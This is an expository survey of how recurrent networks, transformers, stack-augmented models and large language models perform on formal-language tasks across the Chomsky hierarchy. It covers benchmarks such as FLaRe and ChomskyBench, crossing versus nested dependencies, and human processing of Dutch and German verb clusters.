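### Choosing the strings

Most benchmarks take a few well-known languages from each class of the Chomsky hierarchy. *MLRegTest* (2023) instead covers the regular class in depth, with 1,800 languages sorted into 16 groups by the kind of long-distance dependency a recognizer has to check.

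Butoi and colleagues next sample strings that belong to each language. They choose a length first, with every possible length equally likely, and then a string of that length. Sampling uniformly from all strings up to some length would give mostly long ones. For example, about half of all strings of 0s and 1s with at most 40 symbols have exactly 40. For a regular language, they follow a random path through its automaton. Their algorithm computes the probability of each move in advance, given the current state and the number of symbols still to come, so that the path always ends at the right length.

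Researchers usually sample strings from a context-free language by giving each grammar rule a probability and choosing rules at random according to those probabilities. Some strings come up many times, so a careless split could put the same string in both the training and the test data. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by putting all copies of a string on the same side of the split.

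Recognizers also need strings outside the language, and useful ones are harder to find. Marked Copy is the language of strings such as 001#001, with a # between two identical halves. If a program picks 41 symbols at random from 0, 1 and #, the chance of getting a single # in the middle is about 3 in 100 million. A network could reject almost all of these random strings by checking only the # signs.

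Butoi and colleagues therefore generate only half of their negative strings at random. They make the other half by inserting, deleting or replacing symbols in strings from the language, usually very few, and discard any result that still belongs to the language. These edited strings are meant to be harder, and on the two languages where Butoi and colleagues checked, the transformer had the most trouble with strings only one or two edits away from the language.

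This method doesn't work for a language that contains nearly every string, because random attempts would almost never produce a non-member. *MLRegTest* solves the problem for regular languages by building an automaton for the non-members, but this isn't possible for many higher classes.

Finally, researchers have to decide how much longer the test strings should be than the training strings. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023) criticized earlier studies for testing networks only slightly beyond their training lengths and for using different criteria of success. They proposed a score that is higher when a network generalizes from less training data. The two studies compared below used training strings of up to 40 symbols and test strings of up to 500.

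### String-to-string tasks and types of memory

Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 networks on their 15 string-to-string tasks. To reverse a string, for example, the network reads the string followed by one blank for each symbol of the answer, and outputs one symbol of the answer at each blank. A task's level in the hierarchy depends on the machine needed to compute the function, not on the strings. The inputs and outputs of Reverse String can be any strings of a's and b's, which form a regular language, but reversing them requires a stack.

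The networks trained on strings of 1 to 40 symbols, newly generated throughout training, and were tested on strings of 41 to 500 symbols. The table gives the percentage of output symbols that the best of ten runs got right. Random guessing would score 50%, or 20% on Bucket Sort, which requires sorting a string over a five-symbol alphabet. The Stack-RNN and Tape-RNN are simple recurrent networks with an added differentiable stack or tape.

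| Task | Level | Simple RNN | LSTM | Transformer | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Regular | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reverse String | Deterministic context-free | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Duplicate String | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100.0 |
| Bucket Sort | Context-sensitive | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |

On the first three tasks, the recurrent networks' scores match the hierarchy exactly. Delétang and colleagues concluded that a network's type of memory predicts which tasks it will generalize on. The results on Bucket Sort support this conclusion but don't fit the ranking of the classes. Sorting only requires counting how often each symbol occurs, and an LSTM can count, so the LSTM does better than the network with a tape.

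Some networks scored poorly even with the type of memory a task required. The Tape-RNN scored 58.5% on binary multiplication, which takes more steps than the network performs. The Stack-RNN scored 56.2% on solving equations, where the unknown comes before the result and the network has to keep track of several possible values at once.

When the networks succeeded, they seem to have learned the expected methods. On Reverse String, the Stack-RNN pushed symbols until the input ended and then popped them until the stack was empty. On Parity, it didn't use its stack for storage. The simple RNN's hidden vectors on Parity fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the answer so far and the last symbol.

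The transformer generalized on only two of the 15 tasks, Bucket Sort and a regular task called Even Pairs. Delétang and colleagues tried five ways of encoding positions and suspected that the transformer failed because longer strings contain positions beyond the training range. On Reverse String, the network's first-layer activations for strings of 50 symbols looked much like those for 40, but those for 150 looked completely different. Unfamiliar positions may be part of the explanation, but on Parity transformers also face the sensitivity problem described in the previous section.

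More training data didn't help the networks that failed, and Delétang and colleagues suggested that this might imply hard limits to what scaling can achieve. This suggestion goes beyond their evidence because, as they acknowledge, training may have failed to find weights that would work.

### Recognizers for 18 languages

Butoi and colleagues turned these tasks from functions into languages. Duplicate String became Marked Copy, and Reverse String became Marked Reversal, which contains strings such as 001#100. Their benchmark, FLaRe, has seven regular, four context-free and seven context-sensitive languages.

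They trained simple RNNs, LSTMs and transformers, each with five layers and about 64,000 weights, on 10,000 labelled strings per language. They used two validation sets. The training program doesn't adjust the weights directly on validation strings, but it uses them to decide when to lower the learning rate, when to stop and which version of the network to keep.

With validation strings of at most 40 symbols, the data don't show how to extend the rule to longer strings, so the result reflects the network's inductive bias. Butoi and colleagues report the average of ten runs for this test. With validation strings of up to 80 symbols, the program can keep versions of the network that work beyond the training lengths. Butoi and colleagues call this the expressivity test and report the best of 40 runs. Even the best run can fall short of what an architecture can express. For example, the transformer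 reached only 60% on Parity, although Chiang and Cholak had constructed a transformer that recognizes it.

The table gives the percentage of correct decisions on strings of up to 500 symbols, where guessing would score about 50%. Dyck-(2,3) is the Dyck language with two types of bracket and at most three open at once. Majority contains the strings with more 1s than 0s.

| Language | Class | Transformer: bias | Transformer: best | Simple RNN: bias | Simple RNN: best | LSTM: bias | LSTM: best |
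|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Regular | 56 | 60 | 71 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Dyck-(2,3) | Regular | 70 | 82 | 95 | 100 | 91 | 98 |
| Majority | Deterministic context-free | 97 | 100 (rounded) | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| Marked Reversal | Deterministic context-free | 64 | 87 | 70 | 95 | 74 | 95 |
| Marked Copy | Context-sensitive | 63 | 86 | 76 | 95 | 69 | 95 |

Majority was the only language above the regular class that any architecture recognized perfectly. The LSTM did so, and the transformer came close. The simple RNN and the LSTM did better than the transformer on most languages.

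A network could score 95% on Marked Reversal or Marked Copy without comparing the two halves of the string. Half the test strings belong to the language, about a quarter are random, and about a quarter are edited. A network that accepts every string with a single # exactly in the middle will be right about all the members and almost all the random strings. It will also reject most of the edited strings, because a single insertion or deletion moves the # off centre. It will be wrong mainly when an edit has replaced a 0 with a 1 or a 1 with a 0. By a rough calculation, this network would score between 92% and 97%.

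Unmarked Reversal, the same language without the #, allows a similar shortcut. Checking only that the length is even would score about 80%, and the simple RNN's best score was 81%. The LSTM reached 88%, so it must have learned more than the length check.

These calculations don't prove that the networks used such shortcuts, but Butoi and colleagues found similar errors in another language, Cycle Navigation. Its strings list moves around a ring of five positions and end with a digit for the final position. All three architectures stopped at 93% because they had trouble rejecting correctly formatted strings with the wrong digit. More training data and more negative strings of this kind didn't solve the problem.

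Extra feedback during training helped less than many researchers had expected. Some of the networks also learned to predict the next symbol, which improved their results on some languages and worsened them on others. Training on the yes-or-no answer alone gave the best results more often than any other method.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found that transformers fail on Parity, but they rank the architectures differently on many other tasks. On Bucket Sort, Delétang and colleagues' LSTM scored 99.3% and their simple RNN 27.9%. In FLaRe, the simple RNN did better than the LSTM, with a best score of 96% against 83%. The studies differ in much more than the choice between functions and languages:

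| | String-to-string study | Recognizer study |
|---|---|---|
| Network's answer | A whole string | Accept or reject |
| Training data | New strings throughout | The same 10,000 strings |
| Transformer's view of the input | All positions | Only the current and earlier positions |
| Position encodings | Best of five | One |
| Reported score | Best of 10 runs | Average of 10 runs, or best of 40 |
| Networks with a stack or tape | Yes | No |

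Butoi and colleagues think their simple RNN may have done better because it had several layers, a different activation function and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. These changes have nothing to do with recognition, so finding out how much the type of task matters would require training the same networks on both versions.

FLaRe's results on Even Pairs, which only requires checking whether a string's first and last symbols are the same, differ from those of Delétang and colleagues mostly because the two studies report different scores. In FLaRe's inductive bias test, the transformer averaged 99% and the simple RNN 60%, whereas Delétang and colleagues found the simple RNN slightly better. But they reported the best run, and in FLaRe the best run of every architecture reached 100%.

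FLaRe includes no network with a stack or tape, so it doesn't contradict Delétang and colleagues' main conclusion about memory. *StackTrans* (2025) gives that conclusion some further support. It adds a stack to a small transformer and reports better results than a standard transformer gets on tasks modelled on Delétang and colleagues', particularly the regular and deterministic context-free ones.

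In both studies, the hierarchy is a poor guide to how ordinary transformers perform. They fail on Parity, which is regular, but nearly master Majority, which isn't. Yang and colleagues found that C-RASP, the small programming language for counting, remains a better guide when the training strings are longer. When they trained transformers on regular languages with strings of up to 200 symbols instead of 50, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 500 symbols for languages with a C-RASP program, but usually collapsed soon after 200 for the others.

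### Prompting large language models with formal tasks

Large language models can also attempt such tasks without further training, if the prompt describes the rule. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduced ChomskyBench, a set of 115 tasks from all four levels of the hierarchy. In many of the tasks, the model must simulate an automaton and report details of its run. In one, the model is given a description of a linear bounded automaton for even-length palindromes and must report the number of steps the automaton takes on abba, its final state and two counts of the marks it leaves on the tape. An answer counts as correct only if every part is right.

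The 12 models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results describe an earlier generation of models. The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers for five of the 12.

| Model | Regular | Deterministic context-free | Other context-free | Context-sensitive | Recursively enumerable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33.3 | 20.7 | 28.6 | 25.0 | 21.7 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.7 | 20.7 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 13.0 | 23.5 |
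| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3 | 20.7 | 23.8 | 7.1 | 13.0 | 20.9 |
| GPT-5 | 25.0 | 6.9 | 19.0 | 21.4 | 21.7 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 12.5 |

The scores Dong and colleagues report don't support their conclusion that performance is "strictly stratified" by the hierarchy. Most models do best on regular tasks, but GPT-5 does worst on deterministic context-free tasks and DeepSeek V3.1 does worst on regular ones. When DeepSeek V3.1 had 32 attempts at each task and needed only one correct answer, its average rose to 39.1%. It solved 64.7% of the nondeterministic context-free tasks but only 13.6% of the regular ones.

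Each level has so few tasks that one or two answers can change the order. The paper lists 15 tasks in the "other context-free" group but reports a GPT-4o score of 4.8% there, which is less than one task in 15.

The palindrome task is also flawed because its automaton has two rules for the same state and symbol. One rule moves right, and the other marks the symbol and moves left. The solver has to work out from short comments when each rule applies, so a wrong answer could come from the unclear task rather than difficulty with a class of languages.

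Dong and colleagues also used DeepSeek V3.1 to grade the models' mistakes. It gave most of them high marks for understanding the terminology and lower marks for applying the automaton's rules correctly. This suggests that the models lost track of the state during long simulations, although DeepSeek V3.1 was also one of the models tested.

Two other benchmarks put a context-free grammar in the prompt. *RELIC* (2025) tests whether a model can tell if a randomly generated grammar can produce a given string. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026), the model uses a paired grammar to translate sentences of 3 to 50 words between two invented languages. GPT-5 was nearly perfect on the shortest sentences and smallest grammars. Its accuracy dropped sharply as the grammar grew and less sharply as the sentences got longer. The hierarchy can't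 explain the drop, because all these grammars belong to the same class.

Because these prompts supply the rule, they test whether a model can apply a grammar, not whether it can learn one from examples.

### Learning from samples of context-free grammars

Networks trained on sampled strings can learn a lot of hierarchical structure if the test strings resemble the training strings. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained transformers on invented context-free grammars whose strings have many locally plausible analyses. Neighbouring symbols often don't reveal which phrase they belong to, so a parser has to compare analyses of longer stretches.

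The networks, similar in size to the small version of GPT-2, produced almost entirely grammatical strings. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) reports that the strings had up to 729 symbols and that more than 10⁸⁰ of them were possible. The networks could not have memorized them all. The networks also seem to have represented the structure internally. Allen-Zhu and Li could recover the phrases from the hidden vectors, and some attention heads connected phrase boundaries much as a standard parsing algorithm does when it combines short phrases into longer ones.

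However, these strings have a maximum length, so the experiment shows that transformers can learn complex phrase structure but doesn't show whether they learn rules that apply at any depth.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports similar success on brackets. After training on 10,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket and up to ten open at once, two-layer transformers correctly matched 98.2% to 100% of brackets at least ten positions apart. FLaRe's transformer averaged only 70% on two types of bracket with at most three open. The two tests measure different things. Another important difference is that the first test drew its sequences from the training distribution, while most of FLaRe's test strings were longer than any in training.

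*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) examines how much data this learning requires. The grammars have L levels, and each symbol becomes two or three symbols at the next level down. The network receives only the finished string and has to predict the symbol at the top of the tree.

Their proposed explanation resembles distributional learning. If two pairs of neighbouring symbols come from the same nonterminal, they tend to occur with the same top symbols. A learner can group such pairs together, replace each group with a new symbol and repeat the process one level higher. The number of training strings required is roughly proportional to

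v · m₃ · m₂^(L−1) · (2/p²)^(L−1)

where v is the number of symbols at each level, m₂ and m₃ are the numbers of two-part and three-part rules per symbol, and p is the probability of choosing a two-part rule. If p is ½ and each symbol has one two-part rule, an extra level requires 8 times as much data and makes the typical string 2.5 times as long. The data required therefore grows as a modest power of string length, although the number of possible strings grows exponentially.

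Experiments with transformers and with convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring inputs layer by layer, matched the predicted growth. In the three-level experiments, a network with the branching pattern built in needed far less data than a transformer. But Parley and colleagues gave the networks the correct top symbol for every training string and used grammars without recursion.

In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) trained small transformers on recursive grammars. In one grammar, S becomes x with probability p, or "(S and S)" with probability 1 − p. When p is above ½, a derivation contains 1/(2p − 1) occurrences of S on average, which is 1.25 when p is 0.9 and 5 when p is 0.6. If the network makes the same small error in predicting how each S will expand, its total error is proportional to this number, so more recursion leads to a larger total error. The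 trained networks' errors followed this general pattern.

Schulz and colleagues then tested the effects of length and depth separately. They gave a transformer trained on nested parentheses two kinds of unusual context. One kind grew longer by adding complete groups at the same depth, and the other grew deeper by opening parentheses without closing them. The correct probabilities for the next symbol were the same in every case. The network's error stayed low as the context got longer but grew with depth. Deeply nested strings are rare in random samples, so a network can have a low average error and still handle them badly.

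GPT-5.1 Instant showed the same pattern in a small test with arithmetic expressions. It solved all five long expressions with little nesting but only two of five nested seven levels deep. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, solved them all, although Schulz and colleagues couldn't rule out that it used a calculator.

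## Networks trained on copying and crossing dependencies

Researchers who train networks on languages just above the context-free class often start with aⁿbⁿcⁿ. In *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages* (2001), Gers and Schmidhuber reported that an LSTM had learned it. As far as they knew, it was the first recurrent network to learn a context-sensitive language.

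In *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained a network with only two memory cells to predict every symbol that could come next. When the training strings went up to n = 10, the network was correct up to n = 28 on average. When they went up to n = 40, it was correct up to n = 500, the longest length tested. A different training method, which uses information from all earlier steps to adjust the weights, did better. One network trained this way only up to n = 10 was correct up to n = 10,000.

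The trained LSTM used its two cells as the two counters this language requires. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* (Rodríguez, 2001) found that simple recurrent networks can also count, and copy and store their counts.

Counting is also enough for aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ, the language from the Swiss German proof, but not for ww, where the order of the symbols matters. Some experiments on "crossing dependencies" test only counting, and others test memory for order.

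### Matched languages on both sides of the boundary

Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld compared languages that have similar patterns but belong to different classes:

| Pattern | Context-free | Tree-adjoining | Multiple context-free but not tree-adjoining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | w followed by its mirror image | ww | www |
| Two matched pairs of letters | aⁿbᵐcᵐdⁿ (nested) | aⁿbᵐcⁿdᵐ (crossing) | O₂: the same letters in any order |
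| Equal numbers of each letter | aⁿbⁿ | aⁿbⁿcⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ | aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿeⁿ, and MIX |

If the classes predicted difficulty, scores should fall from left to right. The networks were LSTMs and transformers with one or two layers, and each score is the average of three runs.

In the copying task, the networks had to accept or reject whole strings. The training strings covered most of the possible w's with up to 11 letters, and the harder tests used w's of 12 and 13 letters. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions; guessing would score 50%.

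| Language | Transformer: up to 11 | Transformer: 12 | Transformer: 13 | LSTM: up to 11 | LSTM: 12 | LSTM: 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 99.5 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 97.8 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| ww | 99.5 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 97.2 | 95.7 | 90.4 |
| www | 99.5 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 99.4 | 98.6 | 87.5 |

When w was one letter longer than in training, the transformer's accuracy fell to chance on all the languages, including the context-free one. One likely reason is that matching letters in ww are always |w| positions apart, so a w of 12 letters requires comparing letters 12 positions apart, which training never required. The longer strings also contain positions that did not occur in training.

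The LSTM scored much higher, but the test was fairly easy because the strings outside the language were random. A random string of even length usually differs from a copy in about half of its letter pairs, so a network that compared only four pairs would wrongly accept about one such string in 16 and score about 97%. We can't tell from the scores whether the LSTM compared more than four. In the FLaRe benchmark, where many wrong strings differ from a correct one by only an edit or two, the LSTM averaged 69% on marked copies.

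### Crossing as a counting problem

For the two matched pairs of letters, Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld trained the networks to predict which symbols could come next, because networks trained to accept or reject strings had relied on misleading cues. A string counts as correct only if the network gets every prediction right. In training, n and m went up to 50. In the longer tests, at least one of them was in the range shown.

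| Language | Network | 1–50 | 51–100 | 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbᵐcᵐdⁿ (nested) | Transformer | 99.8 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| | Transformer without position encodings | 100.0 | 98.0 | 23.0 |
| | LSTM | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| aⁿbᵐcⁿdᵐ (crossing) | Transformer | 100.0 | 7.2 | 0.0 |
| | Transformer without position encodings | 100.0 | 92.3 | 27.0 |
| | LSTM | 100.0 | 99.2 | 81.3 |

Removing the position encodings affected the transformer far more than changing from nesting to crossing dependencies. The network could still get some information about position, because each symbol could attend only to itself and earlier symbols. This result fits the theory of Huang and colleagues, whose guarantee of length generalization also covers transformers without position encodings if the C-RASP program for the language doesn't refer to positions. Removing the encodings would not help a copying network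 in which every symbol can attend to the whole string, because the network couldn't distinguish different orders of the same letters.

The attention patterns suggest why nesting and crossing were about equally hard for the transformer. In the crossing language, each symbol attended to all the visible symbols of its own kind and of the matching kind. A c, for example, attended to the a's and c's before it and gave little attention to the b's. In the head that Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld measured, 93% of the attention went to symbols of these two kinds. The nested language gave the same pattern with different pairs of letters.

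These heads collected information about whole groups of letters, which is all that counting requires. They didn't link the first a to the first c, as a linguist would when drawing the dependencies. For a network that counts, nesting and crossing differ only in which letters are paired.

The copying networks did link individual symbols. In one network trained on ww, each symbol's strongest attention went to its counterpart in the other half 93.4% of the time. But Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld chose the heads with the clearest patterns and didn't test whether the networks depended on those heads.

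On strings made of equal blocks of n letters, with n between 101 and 150, a transformer without position encodings scored 91% with two blocks, 36% with three, 24% with four and 3% with five. Each extra block adds another count to check and makes the strings longer, so the decline can't be attributed to language class alone. The LSTM scored 100% with two, three and five blocks but only 49% with four, which no ranking of the classes would predict.

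Both networks scored perfectly on MIX and O₂ at lengths seen in training. When MIX strings had five of each letter instead of at most four, the transformer scored 66% and the LSTM 70%, on a measure that gives equal weight to strings inside and outside the language. On O₂, the LSTM stayed at 99% or above in both longer tests, while the transformer fell to 61% and then 45%. The C-RASP theory predicts that transformers will generalize to longer MIX strings, but only if the training strings are long enough, and here they had at most 12 letters. There was still some evidence that the transformer counted letters in MIX, because a small additional network could estimate each letter's running total from the transformer's vectors with much less error than when the totals were shuffled.

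Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld saw no significant change in behaviour at the boundaries between classes. They suggest that the classes of mildly context-sensitive grammars may not correspond directly to what transformers can express. Their results support this, but the similar behaviour on nesting and crossing is partly due to the choice of languages, since a network can solve both by counting.

### A network built from rotations

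Bernardy and Lappin (2022), in *Assessing the Unitary RNN as an End-to-End Compositional Model of Syntax*, tried a different kind of recurrent network on the Swiss German pattern. In a unitary recurrent network, every symbol has its own matrix Q, which rotates the hidden vector:

hₜ = Qₜ hₜ₋₁

A rotation preserves a vector's length and can be reversed, so with exact arithmetic the network loses no information as it reads. Bernardy and Lappin compared the network with an LSTM on aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ, training on strings with m + n below 8 and testing on strings with m + n below 10.

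The best LSTMs and the best unitary networks got fewer than 10% of the test strings wrong on average, but neither type was reliable on strings longer than those in training. The LSTMs generally did better on the new lengths. Adding hidden units made the LSTMs worse and the unitary networks better.

This test used few distinct strings. The training set had 51,200 strings, but at most 36 of them were distinct if m and n can be zero. The full test language has 55 strings, so about two thirds of the test repeated strings from training. A network that had memorized those 36 and failed on the rest would get about 35% wrong. The best networks must therefore have handled many of the 19 new strings, but success on so few strings is weak evidence that they learned a general rule.

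The unitary network did much better on nested brackets of five types, including brackets nested more deeply than in training. Bernardy and Lappin cite an analysis of a similar network, in which the matrix for each closing bracket had become nearly the inverse of the matrix for its opening bracket. The closing bracket therefore nearly undoes the rotation applied by the opening bracket.

In principle, the same method could work for aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ. If a and b rotate the vector in separate planes, c can undo the a's even though the b's come in between. Training may have failed to find this solution, so the network's poor results on longer strings don't show that it can't handle crossing dependencies.

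### Remembering the order of symbols

*The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (DuSell and Chiang, 2022) used languages that can't be solved by counting. One is w#w, which they compare to the Bambara "whichever" construction, with # in place of "o". Another is ww′, where the second half repeats the first in a different alphabet, as in 011233, where 2 stands for 0 and 3 stands for 1. They compare this to Swiss German, where the first half consists of nouns and the second of verbs. ww′ matches Swiss German more closely than aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ does, because the two kinds of symbol in each half can come in any order.

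A single stack returns symbols in reverse order, but three stacks are enough to read w#w without pausing. To read abcd#abcd, a machine can work as follows:

1. Push a and b onto stack 1.
2. Push c and d onto stack 2, and meanwhile move b and a from stack 1 to stack 3, which leaves a on top.
3. Match the second a and b against stack 3, and meanwhile move d and c from stack 2 to stack 1, which leaves c on top.
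4. Match the second c and d against stack 1.

DuSell and Chiang trained five kinds of network to predict the next symbol in a string. One was a plain LSTM, and the other four were LSTMs with stacks. Two of these had one superposition stack, which averages the results of pushing, popping and doing nothing. Another had three superposition stacks, and the last had a nondeterministic stack, which tracks many possible sequences of actions at once. Training strings had 40 to 80 symbols and test strings had 40 to 100. The table shows which networks came close to the best possible predictions in their best of ten runs.

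| Language | Networks that learned it |
|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | All five |
| w#wᴿ#w, where wᴿ is w reversed | Three superposition stacks; nondeterministic stack |
| w#w | Nondeterministic stack |
| ww′ | Nondeterministic stack |
| ww | None |

The reversed copy in w#wᴿ#w gives the network extra steps to move symbols between stacks. Without those steps, only the nondeterministic stack performed well enough, probably because its parallel runs can act as several stacks. On w#wᴿ#w, however, its predictions got worse for strings longer than those in training.

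Every network failed on ww, in which a string is repeated with nothing marking where the second copy begins. This failure matters less for human language than it might seem, because the constructions that motivate these tests mark the boundary. Bambara puts "o" between the two copies, and in Swiss German the boundary is where the nouns end and the verbs begin.

Butoi and colleagues' results also suggest that marking the boundary between a string's two halves can matter more than the language's class. Their best transformer scored 86% on marked copies, which are not context-free, but only 63% on unmarked mirror images, which are context-free. Part of this difference may come from the transformer checking only that the # marker is in the middle.

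Transformers can also copy without a stack. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) describes a method in which the network takes the last few symbols it has written, finds the same sequence in the original and writes the symbol that comes next there. This works only if the sequence occurs once in the original. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for the task of finding the symbol that follows a given one. If the given symbol occurs only once, the theory guarantees that transformers can generalize to longer inputs. If it occurs several times, the guarantee depends on which occurrence the task specifies.

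Strings made only of a's and b's are hard for this method. There are only 32 possible five-letter sequences, so a random 13-letter string contains about one repeat on average, and any 37-letter string must contain one. Phrases drawn from a large vocabulary contain far fewer repeats, so a transformer that fails to copy long binary strings might still copy a noun phrase. This wouldn't help it match Swiss German verbs to cases, because the second half of that pattern doesn't repeat the words of the first.

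### Crossing clauses in 32 artificial languages

*Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages* (El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe, 2026) tested networks on more realistic sentences. Its artificial languages have nouns, verbs, adjectives, relative clauses and case markers. They differ in five word-order choices with two options each, such as whether adjectives come before or after nouns, which gives 2⁵ = 32 languages. The basic order is either subject-object-verb or verb-object-subject, because El-Naggar and colleagues know of crossing clauses only in languages with these orders.

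All the languages use English words, with "ga" after subjects, "o" after accusative objects and "ni" after dative objects. A crossing clause in one of them could be "we ga Hans ni house o helped paint". El-Naggar and colleagues generated the sentences from templates, which they checked with a categorial grammar that allows crossing.

For each language, the networks trained on 70,000 sentences of three to eight words, counting case markers as words. These included the simplest crossing clauses, with three noun phrases and two verbs. The longer tests added clauses with four noun phrases and three verbs. Four other tests combined crossing with other structures: a relative clause, two versions of a relative clause containing "and", and one relative clause inside another.

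El-Naggar and colleagues tested three architectures (simple RNN, LSTM and transformer), each with no stack, a superposition stack or a nondeterministic stack. Each of the nine models had about 200,000 weights, and the researchers trained each model five times on every language. The table gives the average perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 33 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 33 equally likely words.

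| Model | Short sentences | 10–20 words | Crossing + relative clause | Crossing + nested relative clauses | Average of all seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | 33.4 | 346 | 377 | 539 | 383 |
| Simple RNN, superposition | 33.3 | 249 | 299 | 438 | 286 |
| Simple RNN, nondeterministic | 33.4 | 333 | 328 | 504 | 344 |
| LSTM | 33.5 | 314 | 277 | 523 | 344 |
| LSTM, superposition | 33.5 | 415 | 364 | 772 | 482 |
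| LSTM, nondeterministic | 34.5 | 517 | 423 | 882 | 554 |
| Transformer | 33.3 | 289 | 287 | 420 | 316 |
| Transformer, superposition | 33.3 | 292 | 290 | 423 | 321 |
| Transformer, nondeterministic | 33.3 | 358 | 308 | 450 | 347 |

The models did almost equally well on short sentences, but all did much worse on complex ones. The simple RNN with a superposition stack had the best average, although the plain LSTM did better on relative clauses and the plain transformer on nested ones. Stacks helped the simple RNN, made the LSTM much worse and gave the transformer no overall benefit. The nondeterministic stack, the only one that had learned ww′ in DuSell and Chiang's experiment, had no clear advantage here.

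Perplexity measures only indirectly whether a model has learned crossing. A model trained on sentences of at most eight words may assign low probability to words after the eighth, or to a relative clause in a position where the training data had none, even if it predicts the right case. El-Naggar and colleagues didn't compare correct sentences with otherwise identical ones containing a wrong case. They also didn't include matched languages in which the same clauses nest, so the high perplexities can't be attributed to crossing in particular.

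They also tested whether the models did better on common word orders. For each model, they calculated the correlation across the 32 languages between perplexity and how common each word order is among the world's languages. A negative correlation means the model did better on common orders. For the simple RNN with a superposition stack, the correlation was significantly negative on all six of the harder tests, ranging from −0.39 to −0.62. The LSTM with the same stack showed a similar pattern despite its poor perplexities. The plain transformer's correlations were positive, from 0.35 to 0.58, on the four tests that combined crossing with other structures.

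El-Naggar and colleagues connect these results to the "less is more" hypothesis, that limited memory can help people learn a language. If limited memory makes some word orders easier to learn, those orders might become more common over generations. But the simple RNN had a worse average perplexity without a stack to add to its memory than with either stack, so limited memory alone doesn't explain why the version with the superposition stack did best.

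The results also varied between runs that differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and other random choices in training. On the harder test with "and", the standard deviation across five seeds was 22% of the mean for the simple RNN with a superposition stack, 49% for the plain simple RNN and 48% for the LSTM with a nondeterministic stack. Averaging over 32 languages reduces this noise in the perplexity table, but the correlations with word order depend on each language's score, which averages only five runs. El-Naggar and colleagues acknowledge that unstable training might explain the poor results of the nondeterministic stacks.

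The ranking of the two stacks also depends on a small design choice. In the main experiment, the simple RNNs and LSTMs had a connection from the top of the stack directly to the final layer. Without it, the simple RNN's average perplexity rose from 286 to 349 with a superposition stack but fell from 344 to 300 with a nondeterministic one, so the nondeterministic stack did better. The superposition version also lost its preference for common word orders. On crossing clauses with a relative clause, its correlation changed from −0.60 to 0.15.

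## Nested and crossed sentences tested on people and language models

If sentences were harder to understand the higher their pattern stood in the Chomsky hierarchy, people would find crossing clauses harder than nested ones. Dutch and German allow a fairly direct comparison, because both languages can put several verbs in a row at the end of a sentence, but in opposite orders. This is how they express "Hans has seen Peter help the children swim":

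| Language | Sentence | Word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | Hans heeft Peter de kinderen zien helpen zwemmen | Hans has Peter the children seen help swim |
| German | Hans hat Peter den Kindern schwimmen helfen sehen | Hans has Peter the children swim help seen |

The Dutch verbs come in the same order as their subjects, so the dependencies cross, while the German verbs come in the reverse order, so they nest.

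### Dutch and German listeners

In *Crossed and Nested Dependencies in German and Dutch*, Bach, Brown and Marslen-Wilson (1986) played recordings of nested German and crossed Dutch sentences to native speakers, who rated them from 1 (easy) to 9 (difficult). The sentences had up to four verbs, and each one with two or more also had a paraphrase that put the clauses one after another, as in "Hans has seen that Peter helped the children to swim". Comparing the two versions separates the difficulty of the word order from that of the events described. German speakers disagree about the form of the last verb, so one German group heard an infinitive and another a participle.

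The table shows how much harder the listeners rated the sentences than their paraphrases.

| Verbs | Dutch | German, infinitive | German, participle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 2.03 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 1.72 | 2.37 | 2.04 |

The Dutch group and the German participle group hardly differed on sentences with two verbs. On sentences with three, both German groups had more trouble than the Dutch group and made more mistakes when asked what each person in the sentence had done. All three groups did worst on questions about the middle person.

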